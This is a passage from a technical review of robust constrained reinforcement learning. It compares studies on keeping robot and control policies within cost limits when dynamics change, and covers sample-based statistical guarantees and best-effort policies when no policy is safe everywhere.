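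The table does not show which value of α is best, because Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of guides and warn that differences between values of α are not statistically significant. But they measured each guide's cost quite accurately, so a violation is good evidence about that guide. The disturbances did not noticeably reduce reward, which here was a bonus for moving around. Most guides earned slightly less than 20.

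A robustly safe policy existed in each of the 43 failures, because a robot that stands still incurs no cost. The failures therefore do not show that the tasks were impossible. When the dynamics can deviate too far for any policy to be robustly safe, Zubia and colleagues suggest looking for the largest deviation that some policy can handle, or accepting a conservative policy that at least reduces the number of violations.

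### The worst environment and the worst tenth

The worst of 64 measured costs is likely to be an outlier and can vary a lot between repetitions of the experiment. Zubia and colleagues therefore also average over the share p of environments in which an agent does worst, which they call the p-tail. With p = 0.1, this averages about six of the 64 combinations, and with p = 1 it is the ordinary average.

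A tail average above the limit refutes absolute robustness, because at least one environment in the tail must also be above it. The worst environment can still exceed the limit when the tail average is below it. The ordinary average can be even further below the worst cost. One guide that trained against the adversary in the one-hazard task had an average cost of 2.7, well within the limit of 5, but its cost was 17.5 over the worst tenth and 38.5 in the worst combination. Another guide, trained with a bonus for unpredictability, had an average cost of 13.2 and a worst cost of 594. A single combination of mass and friction accounted for about 70 per cent of its total cost over the grid.

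### Handing control to a robust guide

The guide is meant to protect a second agent, the student, while it learns to reach a goal under unfamiliar dynamics. The student acts until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. Zubia and colleagues compare the student's cost in its first epoch with that of an agent learning from scratch.

A guide that is robust when it acts alone can still protect a student poorly. The guide with α = 0.29 in the one-hazard task met the limit in all 64 combinations. When it guided a student that chose its actions partly at random, the cost in the first epoch was 19 per cent lower on average than when learning from scratch, but almost three times as high under the worst dynamics. This is probably because the guide takes over in situations it would never have reached by itself, and a low expected cost from the usual starting positions does not guarantee a low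 cost from those situations.

In a longer experiment with five hazards, Zubia and colleagues tested the combination that looked hardest, a heavy robot on a slippery floor. The student was safe almost from the start with a guide trained under random noise, and at first it earned more reward than with a guide trained without noise. This result is encouraging but covers only one combination of mass and friction.

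### Training against a known range of dynamics

The robust algorithms in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* use more information, because they are given the uncertainty set during training. An adversary shifts the dynamics within this set in whatever direction most harms the current policy. Bossens and Nitanda compared 14 algorithms on three tasks, with ten random seeds each. The algorithms had cost limits, robust training, both, or neither.

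The experiments tested the policies at 11 levels of distortion, from 0 to 1. At level x, each uncertain parameter moves a fraction x² of the way from its nominal value to the edge of its range, and the tests cover every combination of directions. If the levels are evenly spaced, six of the 11 move the parameters at most a quarter of the way, so averages over all levels mostly reflect small changes.

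The first task is Cartpole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The limit requires the cart's discounted average speed to be at most 0.15. Bossens and Nitanda report a penalised return, which is the reward minus a fixed weight times any violation. Researchers have used this measure since at least 2020, when Mankowitz and colleagues studied continuous control with misspecified models. Subtracting it from the return gives the average penalty. The results over 176 test environments, after 200,000 training steps, include:

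| Training method | Average return | Average penalty | Lowest penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent, robust, no limit | 62.8 | 489 | −2,196 |
| Mirror descent with limit, not robust | 42.5 | 6.4 | −17.8 |
| Mirror descent with limit, robust | 39.5 | 2.2 | 12.3 |
| Monte Carlo method with limit, not robust | 29.7 | 0.0 | 21.6 |

Robust training reduced the average penalty by two-thirds and the return by only 7 per cent. But the one method in the table with no measurable penalty did not use robust training, and its return was 30 per cent lower than that of non-robust mirror descent. On average, this method stayed about as far below the speed limit as robust mirror descent did, but its margin was more even across the environments, which matters more for a worst-case guarantee than the average does.

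Longer training made the robust policy less safe. After 20,000 steps, it had a return of 34.7, an average penalty of 0.4 and a lowest penalised return of 25.3. After 200,000 steps, the return had risen to 39.5, but the average penalty had risen to 2.2 and the lowest penalised return had fallen by half. The policy may have gained the extra reward by giving up a safety margin that had protected it when the dynamics changed.

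In the second task, the agent buys and sells stock under a limit on its transactions and inventory. After 16,000 steps, even the best policies had costs of 2 to 3 across the distortion levels, above the limit of zero. After 400,000 steps, six of the eight algorithms with a cost limit had almost the same average penalty, about 905, whether or not they had trained robustly. We would expect this if no policy could meet the limit even in the nominal environment, although the experiment doesn't prove that none could. If a policy already fails in the nominal environment, we can't use it to learn how changed dynamics affect safety.

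A larger version of the inventory task has three limits and 64 combinations of directions at each level of distortion. The best robust algorithm met all three limits except at the highest levels. If this result uses averages over the 64 combinations, as the Cartpole curves do, some individual environments at the lower levels may still have broken a limit. Without robust training, the same algorithm had a slightly lower return, 24.9 against 26.0, and a lowest penalised return of −4,664 against −3,118. Robust training therefore did not reduce the return here, but the limits reduced it a lot, since robust mirror descent without them had a return of 95.7.

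### One adversary or several

Earlier methods handled the worst-case dynamics in different ways. According to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, a 2020 method by Russel, Benosman and Van Baar used worst-case values in a standard learning rule but did not account for how the worst-case dynamics change with the policy. Wang and colleagues corrected this in 2022. Sun and colleagues' 2024 algorithm computes one set of worst-case dynamics for the reward and another for the constraint. In Bossens and Nitanda's algorithm, the adversary instead attacks a weighted sum of the reward objective and all the constraints.

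A single adversary is simpler, but it can miss conflicts between limits. In the earlier example with hazards X and Y, the probabilities of the two hazards add up to 1 − 0.6q, where q is the probability of taking action a. The sum does not depend on λ, the unknown feature of the environment. An adversary that weighted both limits equally would therefore score every environment the same, even though the limit on X is hardest to meet at λ = 1 and the limit on Y at λ = 0. It would find the conflict only if the weights changed during training.

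*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* evaluates each constraint in its own worst case and doesn't use weights, partly because of the duality gap described earlier. Its experiments average over three runs and plot costs as curves. The clearest experiment uses a 4-by-6 grid, where hitting an obstacle or leaving the grid incurs a cost of 1 and the limit on the expected discounted cost is 0.2. Moves always succeed in the nominal environment, but in the test each move has a 20 per cent chance of slipping.

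The non-robust algorithm learned the shortest route to the target, which risks violating the limit when the ground is slippery. The robust algorithm learned a longer, safer route and lost 0.1 in reward for each extra step. If every slip beside an obstacle caused a collision, one move beside an obstacle would use up almost the whole limit, and two would exceed it.

The same researchers also trained policies to drive a car out of a valley without exceeding a speed of 0.06 too often, and then raised gravity by 20 per cent. The robust policy had a much lower cost than the non-robust one. However, the researchers also report that both algorithms learned a feasible solution, so it isn't clear that the non-robust policy broke the limit of 4. They chose the size of the uncertainty set by hand from five values. The policy became too cautious when the set was too large, and behaved like the non-robust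 policy when it was too small. If they made this choice using the stronger gravity, the test is weaker evidence of how the method handles changes that a designer has not foreseen.

The third experiment compares three robust algorithms on a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use. The robot ran fastest with the algorithm that ignored the limit, but it used more energy than allowed. Of the other two, the rectified method earned more reward than the method based on multipliers. The experiment measures how much reward is lost by enforcing the limit, but not how a policy's safety changes with the dynamics.

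### Limits on the highest cost in a run

A run can have a low total cost even if one step is disastrous. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the peak cost, the highest cost at any step. Its algorithm minimizes the larger of two numbers: the worst-case loss of reward divided by a constant β, and the amount by which the worst-case peak cost exceeds its limit.

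If β is large, the first number is always small, so the algorithm mainly reduces the violation until that is small too. If losses are at most 1 per step and some policy meets the limit, a β of at least 1/((1 − γ)t) keeps the violation within a tolerance t. At γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 requires a β of at least 100. If no policy meets the limit, the violation is at most the larger of t and the smallest achievable violation. The method therefore still gives a sensible answer when robustness is impossible, but the answer does not show whether any policy meets the limit.

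Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that their method satisfied its constraint in tests with perturbed dynamics, including a version of Cartpole with a continuous force. The measure they constrain equals the true peak cost only when the dynamics are deterministic. At each step, it takes the larger of the current cost and the average future peak. Suppose the current cost is 0.5 and the next step, which is the last, costs 1 or 0 with equal probability. Without discounting, their measure is 0.5, but the average peak is 0.75, because half the runs peak at 1 and the other half at 0.5. A policy could therefore meet a limit of 0.6 on their measure even though its true average peak is above 0.6.

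### Constraints learned from demonstrations

If an agent has to infer the constraint from experts, changed dynamics can affect both the constraint it learns and the policy that satisfies it. Xu and Liu's algorithm addresses this by training the agent to stay safe while an opponent, whose actions represent the misspecified dynamics, pushes it towards danger. They tested the algorithm under random, partly random and adversarial noise. Adversarial noise is the hardest test, because random noise rarely produces the most harmful action at the most harmful moment.

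*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Xu and Liu's method covers a predefined set of dynamics with limited variation. It studies what happens when a learned constraint is used in a different environment, and compares two ways of learning the constraint. One infers a separate cost function, and the other infers a correction to the reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. In the paper's bounds, learning the correction takes (1 − γ)² times as many samples as learning the cost function, or one hundredth as many at γ = 0.9.

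The cost function has a safety guarantee that the correction lacks. When the limits are hard, it prevents forbidden moves in the new environment if they would earn more than the expert's behaviour in both the old environment and the new one. The learner can tell that these moves are forbidden because the expert would otherwise have made them. Like the learned penalty in the earlier example of the two paths, a reward correction can be outweighed by different rewards, and it can also be outweighed by different dynamics.

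The guarantee does not extend to moves that are attractive only in the new environment. Suppose a hot corridor in the old factory is a dead end. The expert has no reason to enter it, so the learned constraint need not penalize it. If the new factory has a goal at the far end of the corridor, the constraint may let the robot walk through.

The guarantee also doesn't cover soft limits. Under a soft limit, a feasible policy can occasionally make any move if its discounted cost is small enough. The learned cost then measures only how harmful a move is, and new dynamics can offset that cost. Most of the limits in the examples above are soft, so the guarantee would not apply to them even with perfect demonstrations. Yue and colleagues argue that a cost function is still preferable here because a change in the rewards doesn't affect it.

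The experiments tested both methods in four small gridworlds. The agent took a random action 5 per cent of the time in the old environments and 10 per cent in the new ones. The reward at the goal also rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, respectively. In the new environments, the learned cost functions led to policies whose costs converged to zero and whose rewards approached the expert's, while the reward corrections led to unsafe policies.

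However, the experiment changed the rewards far more than the dynamics. Raising the share of random actions from 5 to 10 per cent changes each transition by a total-variation distance of at most 0.05, while the reward grew up to fifteenfold. The reward corrections may therefore have failed mostly because the rewards were larger. Separating the two causes would require an experiment that changes only the dynamics.

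Yue and colleagues also bound the reward lost by using an imperfect cost function under new dynamics, assuming that the true constraint stays the same and the agent explores enough. One part of the bound is proportional to the squared error in the learned cost times the squared sine of an angle that measures how much the dynamics differ. The squared sine is 0.03 at 10 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees, so an error that is harmless under similar dynamics can greatly reduce reward under very different ones.

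### Why a learned constraint depends on the dynamics

A driver who avoids hitting a tree also avoids every position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that forbidding these states, as well as the crash itself, doesn't change which policies are best. An expert's demonstrations therefore look the same whether the expert is avoiding only the tree or all of these states. A learner that compares the states an unconstrained agent would visit with those the expert visits will label all of them as forbidden, not just the crash.

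The researchers simulated two cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed them sideways, forwards or backwards. They used about 200 demonstrations for each car and averaged the results over three random seeds. The more agile car could reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest possible drift of about 0.85, while the other could reverse only at 0.1. The set of states from which a crash was inevitable was larger for the less agile car, and the learned constraints roughly matched these sets. For a very agile vehicle, the set is almost the same as the obstacle. The researchers say this explains why earlier experiments, which often used agile systems, seemed to recover the true constraint.

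They then reasoned about transfer from one vehicle to another, without testing it. If the learning is perfect, the learned set always includes the true obstacle, so any policy that stays out of the set is still safe under the new dynamics. A constraint learned from a very agile vehicle works well for a clumsier one, because it forbids little more than the obstacle itself. A constraint learned from a clumsy vehicle makes an agile one avoid states that are safe for it, which can reduce its reward.

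The learned constraint can also make the problem appear impossible. If the agile car starts in a position from which the clumsy one could not avoid a crash, it has already violated the learned constraint, and no policy can satisfy that constraint. The feasible set F(P) is then empty under the learned constraint but not under the true one. One suggested remedy is to collect demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics and forbid only the states that every learned constraint forbids. This should bring the result closer to the true constraint, but if one learner wrongly labels a state as safe, the combined constraint would allow it.

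### How results change with the range of dynamics

Across the studies, larger changes in the dynamics made violations more likely. When trained without disturbances, Zubia and colleagues' guide had difficulty staying safe when mass and friction were far from their nominal values. In the larger inventory task, the best robust algorithm failed only at the highest levels of distortion. Robust training had a less consistent effect on reward. It reduced the return by 7 per cent in Cartpole, left it almost unchanged in the inventory task and led to a longer route in the slippery grid.

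These results don't form a single curve of safety against distance, because the studies changed different things and measured the effects differently:

| Study | Change in dynamics | Measure of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Zubia and colleagues | Mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times nominal | Expected cost in each environment |
| Bossens and Nitanda | Up to the edge of the range used in robust training | Return minus a weighted violation |
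| *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization*, grid | Slipping from 0 to 20 per cent | Expected discounted cost |
| Yue and colleagues | Random actions from 5 to 10 per cent, with larger rewards | Expected discounted cost |

Total-variation distance can be used to compare the two grid experiments. The slippery grid differs from its nominal version by 0.2, at least four times the change in Yue and colleagues' gridworlds. But this distance is of little use for changes in mass or gravity in a simulator with deterministic physics. Even a tiny change in mass moves the robot to a slightly different position, and the distance between two different deterministic outcomes is 1, the maximum. Bounds based on this distance would then allow for the worst possible environment, although the robot's path has hardly changed.

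The experiments also can't show how frequently absolute robustness is impossible, because researchers often chose tasks that have a robust solution. The hazard tasks allow the robot to stand still, and the slippery grid has a safe route. For Cartpole, Bossens and Nitanda made the uncertainty range five times as wide as in an earlier study and shortened the runs so that a policy could still satisfy the constraint. These choices are sensible for comparing algorithms, since a task that no policy can solve makes it hard to tell good algorithms from bad ones. To find the point at which robustness becomes impossible, researchers would need to widen the range until they found no policy that worked, then prove that none existed. Varagapriya's machine-repair calculation came closer to this, as it found a range where no policy met the limit.

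## Statistical guarantees from sampled environments, and weaker aims

If engineers draw test environments at random from the distribution that a policy will encounter in use, they can bound the share of environments in which it fails. Testing in a few dozen hand-picked environments doesn't show how the policy behaves in the rest. The statistical guarantee covers most environments, not all, so a policy can satisfy it without being absolutely robust.

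### How many environments to sample

Suppose an engineer fixes a policy π, draws N environments independently from a distribution D, and finds that π meets the cost limit in all of them. Let q be the share of environments under D in which π exceeds the limit. If q were larger than some tolerance η, each draw would pass with probability below 1 − η, and all N would pass with probability below (1 − η)ᴺ. To keep the chance of such a misleading result at or below β, the engineer needs (1 − η)ᴺ ≤ β, which means

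N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − η))

For η = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is 298.1, so 299 environments are enough. The engineer then has 95 per cent confidence that π fails in at most 1 per cent of environments, because a policy that fails more often than that would pass this test less than one time in 20.

Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013) use this argument in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* to analyse the worst-case performance of a fixed design. Reducing β to one in a million raises N only to 1,375, whereas reducing the failure share η to 0.001 requires 2,995 environments even at 95 per cent confidence. No finite N allows η = 0, so passing the test never proves absolute robustness.

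The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the environments are. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of states or uncertain parameters. But the samples have to be random. Zubia and colleagues used a fixed grid of 64 combinations of mass and friction, so the formula doesn't apply. If they had drawn the combinations at random, a guide that passed all 64 would have had a failure share of at most 4.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

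The bound also doesn't limit how bad the failures are. Suppose 99 per cent of factories match environment A from the locked-corridor example, with the hot room on the left, and 1 per cent match B, with the hot room on the right. A robot that always turns right fails in only 1 per cent of factories, but its cost in those factories is 9, the highest possible.

### Estimated costs and changed distributions

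The bound assumes that the engineer knows J(π, P) exactly in each sampled environment, but in practice they usually have only an average over a limited number of runs. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) account for this in two steps.

1. In each environment, they calculate a bound on performance that is wrong with probability at most α. For costs between 0 and R and m runs, a simple upper bound is the measured average plus R√(ln(1/α)/2m). With locked corridors, 1,000 runs and α = 0.0001, the added margin is 0.61, so the average must be at most 2.39 to show that the robot meets a limit of 3.
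2. They combine the bounds from all the environments. With 300 environments, there is a 3 per cent chance that at least one bound is wrong, which is too high for a guarantee at 99 per cent confidence. Their theorem therefore allows for a few wrong bounds and raises the possible failure share to compensate.

They tested the method on simulated running robots of varying mass and size, among other tasks. The guarantees held in every case and were close to the failure rates estimated from ten million runs. These guarantees apply to average performance in a new environment, not to a single run. A guarantee for the next run needs independent pairs of environment and run, so it can use only one run from each sampled environment.

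The other assumption is that deployment environments come from the sampling distribution. If the deployment and sampling distributions differ by a total-variation distance of d, the failure share can rise from η to η + d. A test on factories with the furnace on the right gives no guarantee for a company that has moved all its furnaces to the left. The guarantee also fails against an adversary, who can choose an environment from the failing 1 per cent. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues leave differences between the two distributions to future work.

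### Choosing the policy from the same samples

The engineer must also choose the policy before seeing the samples. Suppose the engineer tests 1,000 candidate policies on the same 299 environments, and each candidate fails in 1 per cent of environments overall. About 50 of them will pass every test by luck. Alamo and colleagues show that replacing ln(1/β) with ln(n/β) corrects for choosing among n candidates. For n = 1,000, the required number of environments rises from 299 to 986.

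Training usually searches an infinite set of policies. For convex problems, Alamo and colleagues give a bound on the number of samples needed, which grows with the number of adjustable quantities. With ten such quantities, 1,934 samples are enough at the same η and β. But the result assumes that some design always satisfies every sampled case, and this assumption fails when environments conflict.

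The number of samples that determine the solution can also give a bound. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents software for such problems, calls this number the solution's complexity. If removing most of the samples would leave the policy unchanged, the policy is less likely to be overfitted to them. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, used this idea to compare one policy for all environments with a separate policy for each. In one of their benchmarks, a drone must reach a target in unknown wind, and they sampled 200 wind conditions:

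| Method | Promised success probability | Bound on share of conditions that break the promise | Measured share when the wind is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each condition | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.749 |
| One policy trained on all the samples | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.089 |
| One policy for a rectangular set around the samples | 0.065 | 1 | 0.013 |

The bound of 0.056 is the basic one for N = 200 and β = 0.00001. It guarantees only that most new conditions have some policy that reaches the promised success probability, and the drone must know the wind to use the right one. A policy designed for one condition fell short of that probability in about three-quarters of the others. Training one policy for all conditions avoided most of these failures but lowered the success probability that could be promised. Rickard and colleagues also warn that policies with unlimited memory, which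 can be optimal for the sampled environments, may do worse in new ones.

The simplest remedy is to use separate samples for training and testing. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) trained a policy on 300 environments and verified it on 300 others in most of their benchmarks. With 99 per cent confidence, they showed that the policy would miss its performance guarantee in at most 2.7 per cent of new environments. This bound would have been 1.5 per cent if they had known the policy's performance in each test environment exactly, but they could only estimate the dynamics. In their drone benchmark, the guaranteed success probability was 0.710, and the policy fell below it in only 0.3 per cent of new environments. Users can get a better performance guarantee by excluding the worst test environments, but the 2.7 per cent bound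 rises to 5.2 per cent if they exclude five of the 300 and to 7.5 per cent if they exclude ten.

Requiring a policy to pass every test can be too strict if no policy is absolutely robust. A policy that fails in 0.5 per cent of environments is acceptable for η = 0.01, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 299 tests. Alamo and colleagues prove that a search that accepts only designs that pass every test may find nothing even when acceptable designs exist. They recommend allowing some failures and testing more environments. With one failure allowed, the same guarantee requires 473 tests.

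### Uncertainty sets built from data

When engineers have only one factory, its dynamics are fixed, but the engineers know them only from observed transitions. They can form an uncertainty set of all the dynamics reasonably consistent with the data and look for a policy that meets the limit under every one of them.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual way to construct a set of possible environments from samples. For each state and action, engineers count how often each next state followed and turn the frequencies into confidence intervals. They divide the total allowed chance of error, δ, among the intervals, so the chance that at least one interval misses the true probability is at most δ. The set of environments consistent with these intervals then contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy that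 meets the limit throughout the set has at least that probability of meeting it in reality, but it has no guarantee if the set misses the true environment.

In the original factory, 5 of 50 trips down the left corridor ended in the hot zone. The standard exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the hazard probability runs from 0.033 to 0.218. A robot that always turns left has a cost of 0.47 at the estimated probability of 0.1, but 1.03 at the top of the interval, just above the limit of 1. If 50 of 500 trips had ended in the hot zone, the top of the interval would be about 0.13 and the worst-case cost would be 0.61.

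If nobody has tried an action, its intervals run from 0 to 1. An outcome that has never occurred may still be possible. The same sampling bound applies, so the engineers need 299 trips without a hazard to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the hazard's probability is at most 1 per cent. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses confidence sets that include unobserved outcomes. It evaluates safety constraints over these sets but ranks the policies that satisfy the constraints by their ordinary estimated reward, so the reward estimates don't have to be pessimistic.

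Knowing how transitions are related can make the set smaller. In one example from Schnitzer, Abate and Parker's 2026 paper, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable channels, and the chance of success at each position is a known combination of the two reliabilities. Data from one position therefore help predict the chance of success at the others. The resulting set isn't rectangular, so the researchers enclose it in larger sets that are easier to solve. The guarantee still holds because the larger sets also contain the true environment, but fewer policies may meet the limit in every environment they contain.

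When no policy works in every environment in a set built from data, the cause may be a lack of data. If the engineers don't know whether their factory is A or B, they can find out with a test trip down one corridor. More data can't resolve the conflict if the company owns factories of both kinds and needs one policy for all of them.

### Restricting the environments

If no policy meets the limit everywhere, the designer has to give up something. In the locked-corridor example, with p again the probability of turning left, the main candidates at a limit of ε = 3 are:

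| Policy | Cost in A | Cost in B | Worst-case cost | Meets the limit in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 | 0 | 9 | B |
| Always right | 0 | 9 | 9 | A |
| Left half the time | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Neither |

One option is to use a smaller uncertainty set. If the designer excludes B, always turning right has zero cost. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) studies how to find the smallest restriction on an environment that makes an unachievable goal achievable. Here, excluding A and excluding B are equally small restrictions, and only knowledge of the factories can justify choosing between them.

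This approach suits safety-critical systems when the operator can enforce or check the restriction, for example by inspecting the corridors before installing the robot. The strict limit then still applies, under known conditions. But if the designer excludes factory B merely because it makes the problem unsolvable, a robot there still has the maximum cost.

### Penalties and averages

Another option is to replace the strict limit with a penalty. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, apply a Lagrange multiplier to the gap between the worst-case constraint cost and its budget. For a fixed multiplier, the budget only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The budget matters only because the algorithm raises the multiplier while the policy is over budget. If every policy is over budget, the multiplier keeps rising until the constraint cost outweighs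 everything else. In the example, this leads to turning left half the time, which exceeds the limit by 1.5 in both environments.

By contrast, if A and B are equally likely, the average excess is 1.5 for every p between 1/3 and 2/3. A penalty on the average excess therefore doesn't distinguish the 50–50 policy from one with p = 1/3, which meets the limit exactly in A and exceeds it by 3 in B.

Penalties always produce a policy, and they make sense for costs that money can offset, such as energy or wear. They are harder to defend for injuries or legal limits, because with a fixed penalty, a large enough reward can justify any violation. The 50–50 policy is randomized, and Grand-Clément notes that randomized decisions can be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments. Half of the policy's runs also still end in the hot room, so an operator who can't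 accept losing any robots gains little from it.

The designer could also limit the average cost over environments. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) argues that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary, and maximizes expected reward over a set of environments instead. In the example, if A and B are equally likely, every policy has an average cost of 4.5, so the average gives no reason to prefer one. If 70 per cent of factories match A, always turning right has an average cost of 2.7 and meets a limit of 3, but its cost is still 9 in the other 30 per cent.

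Average performance is relatively easy to certify. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses test episodes under different conditions to calculate a high-confidence bound on it, valid within the conditions for which the system was designed. A low average cost also limits the share of failures. Since costs are never negative, the share of environments with a cost above ε is at most the average cost divided by ε. For example, if the average cost is 0.03, at most 1 per cent of environments have a cost above 3.

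A limit on the average across environments is reasonable for a company that bears the total cost across many sites. It doesn't protect workers at a particular site, who don't benefit from the safety of the others. A compromise is to limit the average over only the worst tenth of environments.

### Best-effort policies

The designer can instead keep the strict limit and satisfy it in as many environments as possible. Game theorists and computer scientists distinguish three kinds of policy, which in terms of a cost limit are:

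- A winning policy meets the limit in every environment in the set.
- A dominant policy meets it in every environment where any other policy does.
- A best-effort policy is one that no other policy can improve on by meeting the limit in all the same environments and at least one more.

*Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (2008) proposed best-effort strategies for games in which a player can't force a win. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) summarizes how the three kinds of policy are related. Every winning policy is dominant, and every dominant policy is best-effort. If a winning policy exists, all best-effort policies are winning, so looking for a best-effort policy loses nothing when full success is possible. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) adds that best-effort strategies always exist for the logical goals it studies.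 They also exist for cost limits over any finite list of environments.

These categories separate the two causes of infeasibility. If the only obstacle is that no policy can meet the limit in some environments, a dominant policy still exists, and it meets the limit in all the others. If feasible environments conflict, no policy is dominant. A and B conflict at a limit of 3, so the best-effort policies are those with p at most 1/3, which meet the limit in A, and those with p at least 2/3, which meet it in B. The 50–50 policy isn't best-effort in this sense, because it meets the limit in neither environment and always turning right meets it in one.

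Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to expected return in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Here, one policy strictly dominates another if its expected return is at least as high in every environment and higher in at least one. They look for a policy that has the best possible worst-case return and that no other policy strictly dominates, and prove that one always exists for s-rectangular sets.

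Their simplest example has two actions that lead to a rewarding state with probabilities ξ and 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. At ξ = 0, neither action earns a reward, so all policies have the same worst-case return. But the second action is better at every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always choosing it earns 6.2, compared with 4.5 for the first action.

To find such a policy, their algorithm first computes the policies with the highest worst-case return, then chooses the one among them with the highest best-case return. If there is still a tie, it compares how quickly the returns change as the dynamics move away from the worst or best case. They tested the method on slippery grids with PRISM, a standard program for analysing decision processes. Without the extra step, PRISM chose the best-effort action in between 21 and 90 per cent of states, depending largely on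 the order in which the actions were listed. With it, PRISM chose the best-effort action in every state, and the running time at most roughly doubled.

This result concerns expected return, not a cost limit. In the example, any change in p that lowers the expected cost in A raises it in B, so no policy dominates another on expected cost. Abate and colleagues' criterion therefore selects the 50–50 policy, the only one with the lowest worst-case cost, even though it breaks the limit in both environments. The criterion also cannot narrow the choice among the robot's memoryless policies when all dynamics are possible and costs depend only on the state. These policies then all have the same worst-case cost, and none dominates another, because for any two different policies, each has a lower expected cost than the other in some environment.

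For safety-critical use, a best-effort policy under a strict limit avoids needless failures, because no other policy could meet the limit in all the same environments and in another one too. It also comes with a clear list of the environments where the limit holds. But the best-effort criterion doesn't account for how badly the policy fails elsewhere, and always turning right reaches three times the limit in B. There may also be several best-effort policies that protect different environments. Choosing between A and B means deciding which factory's workers to protect, and the designer must base that choice on something else, such as how common each layout is or how many people work there.
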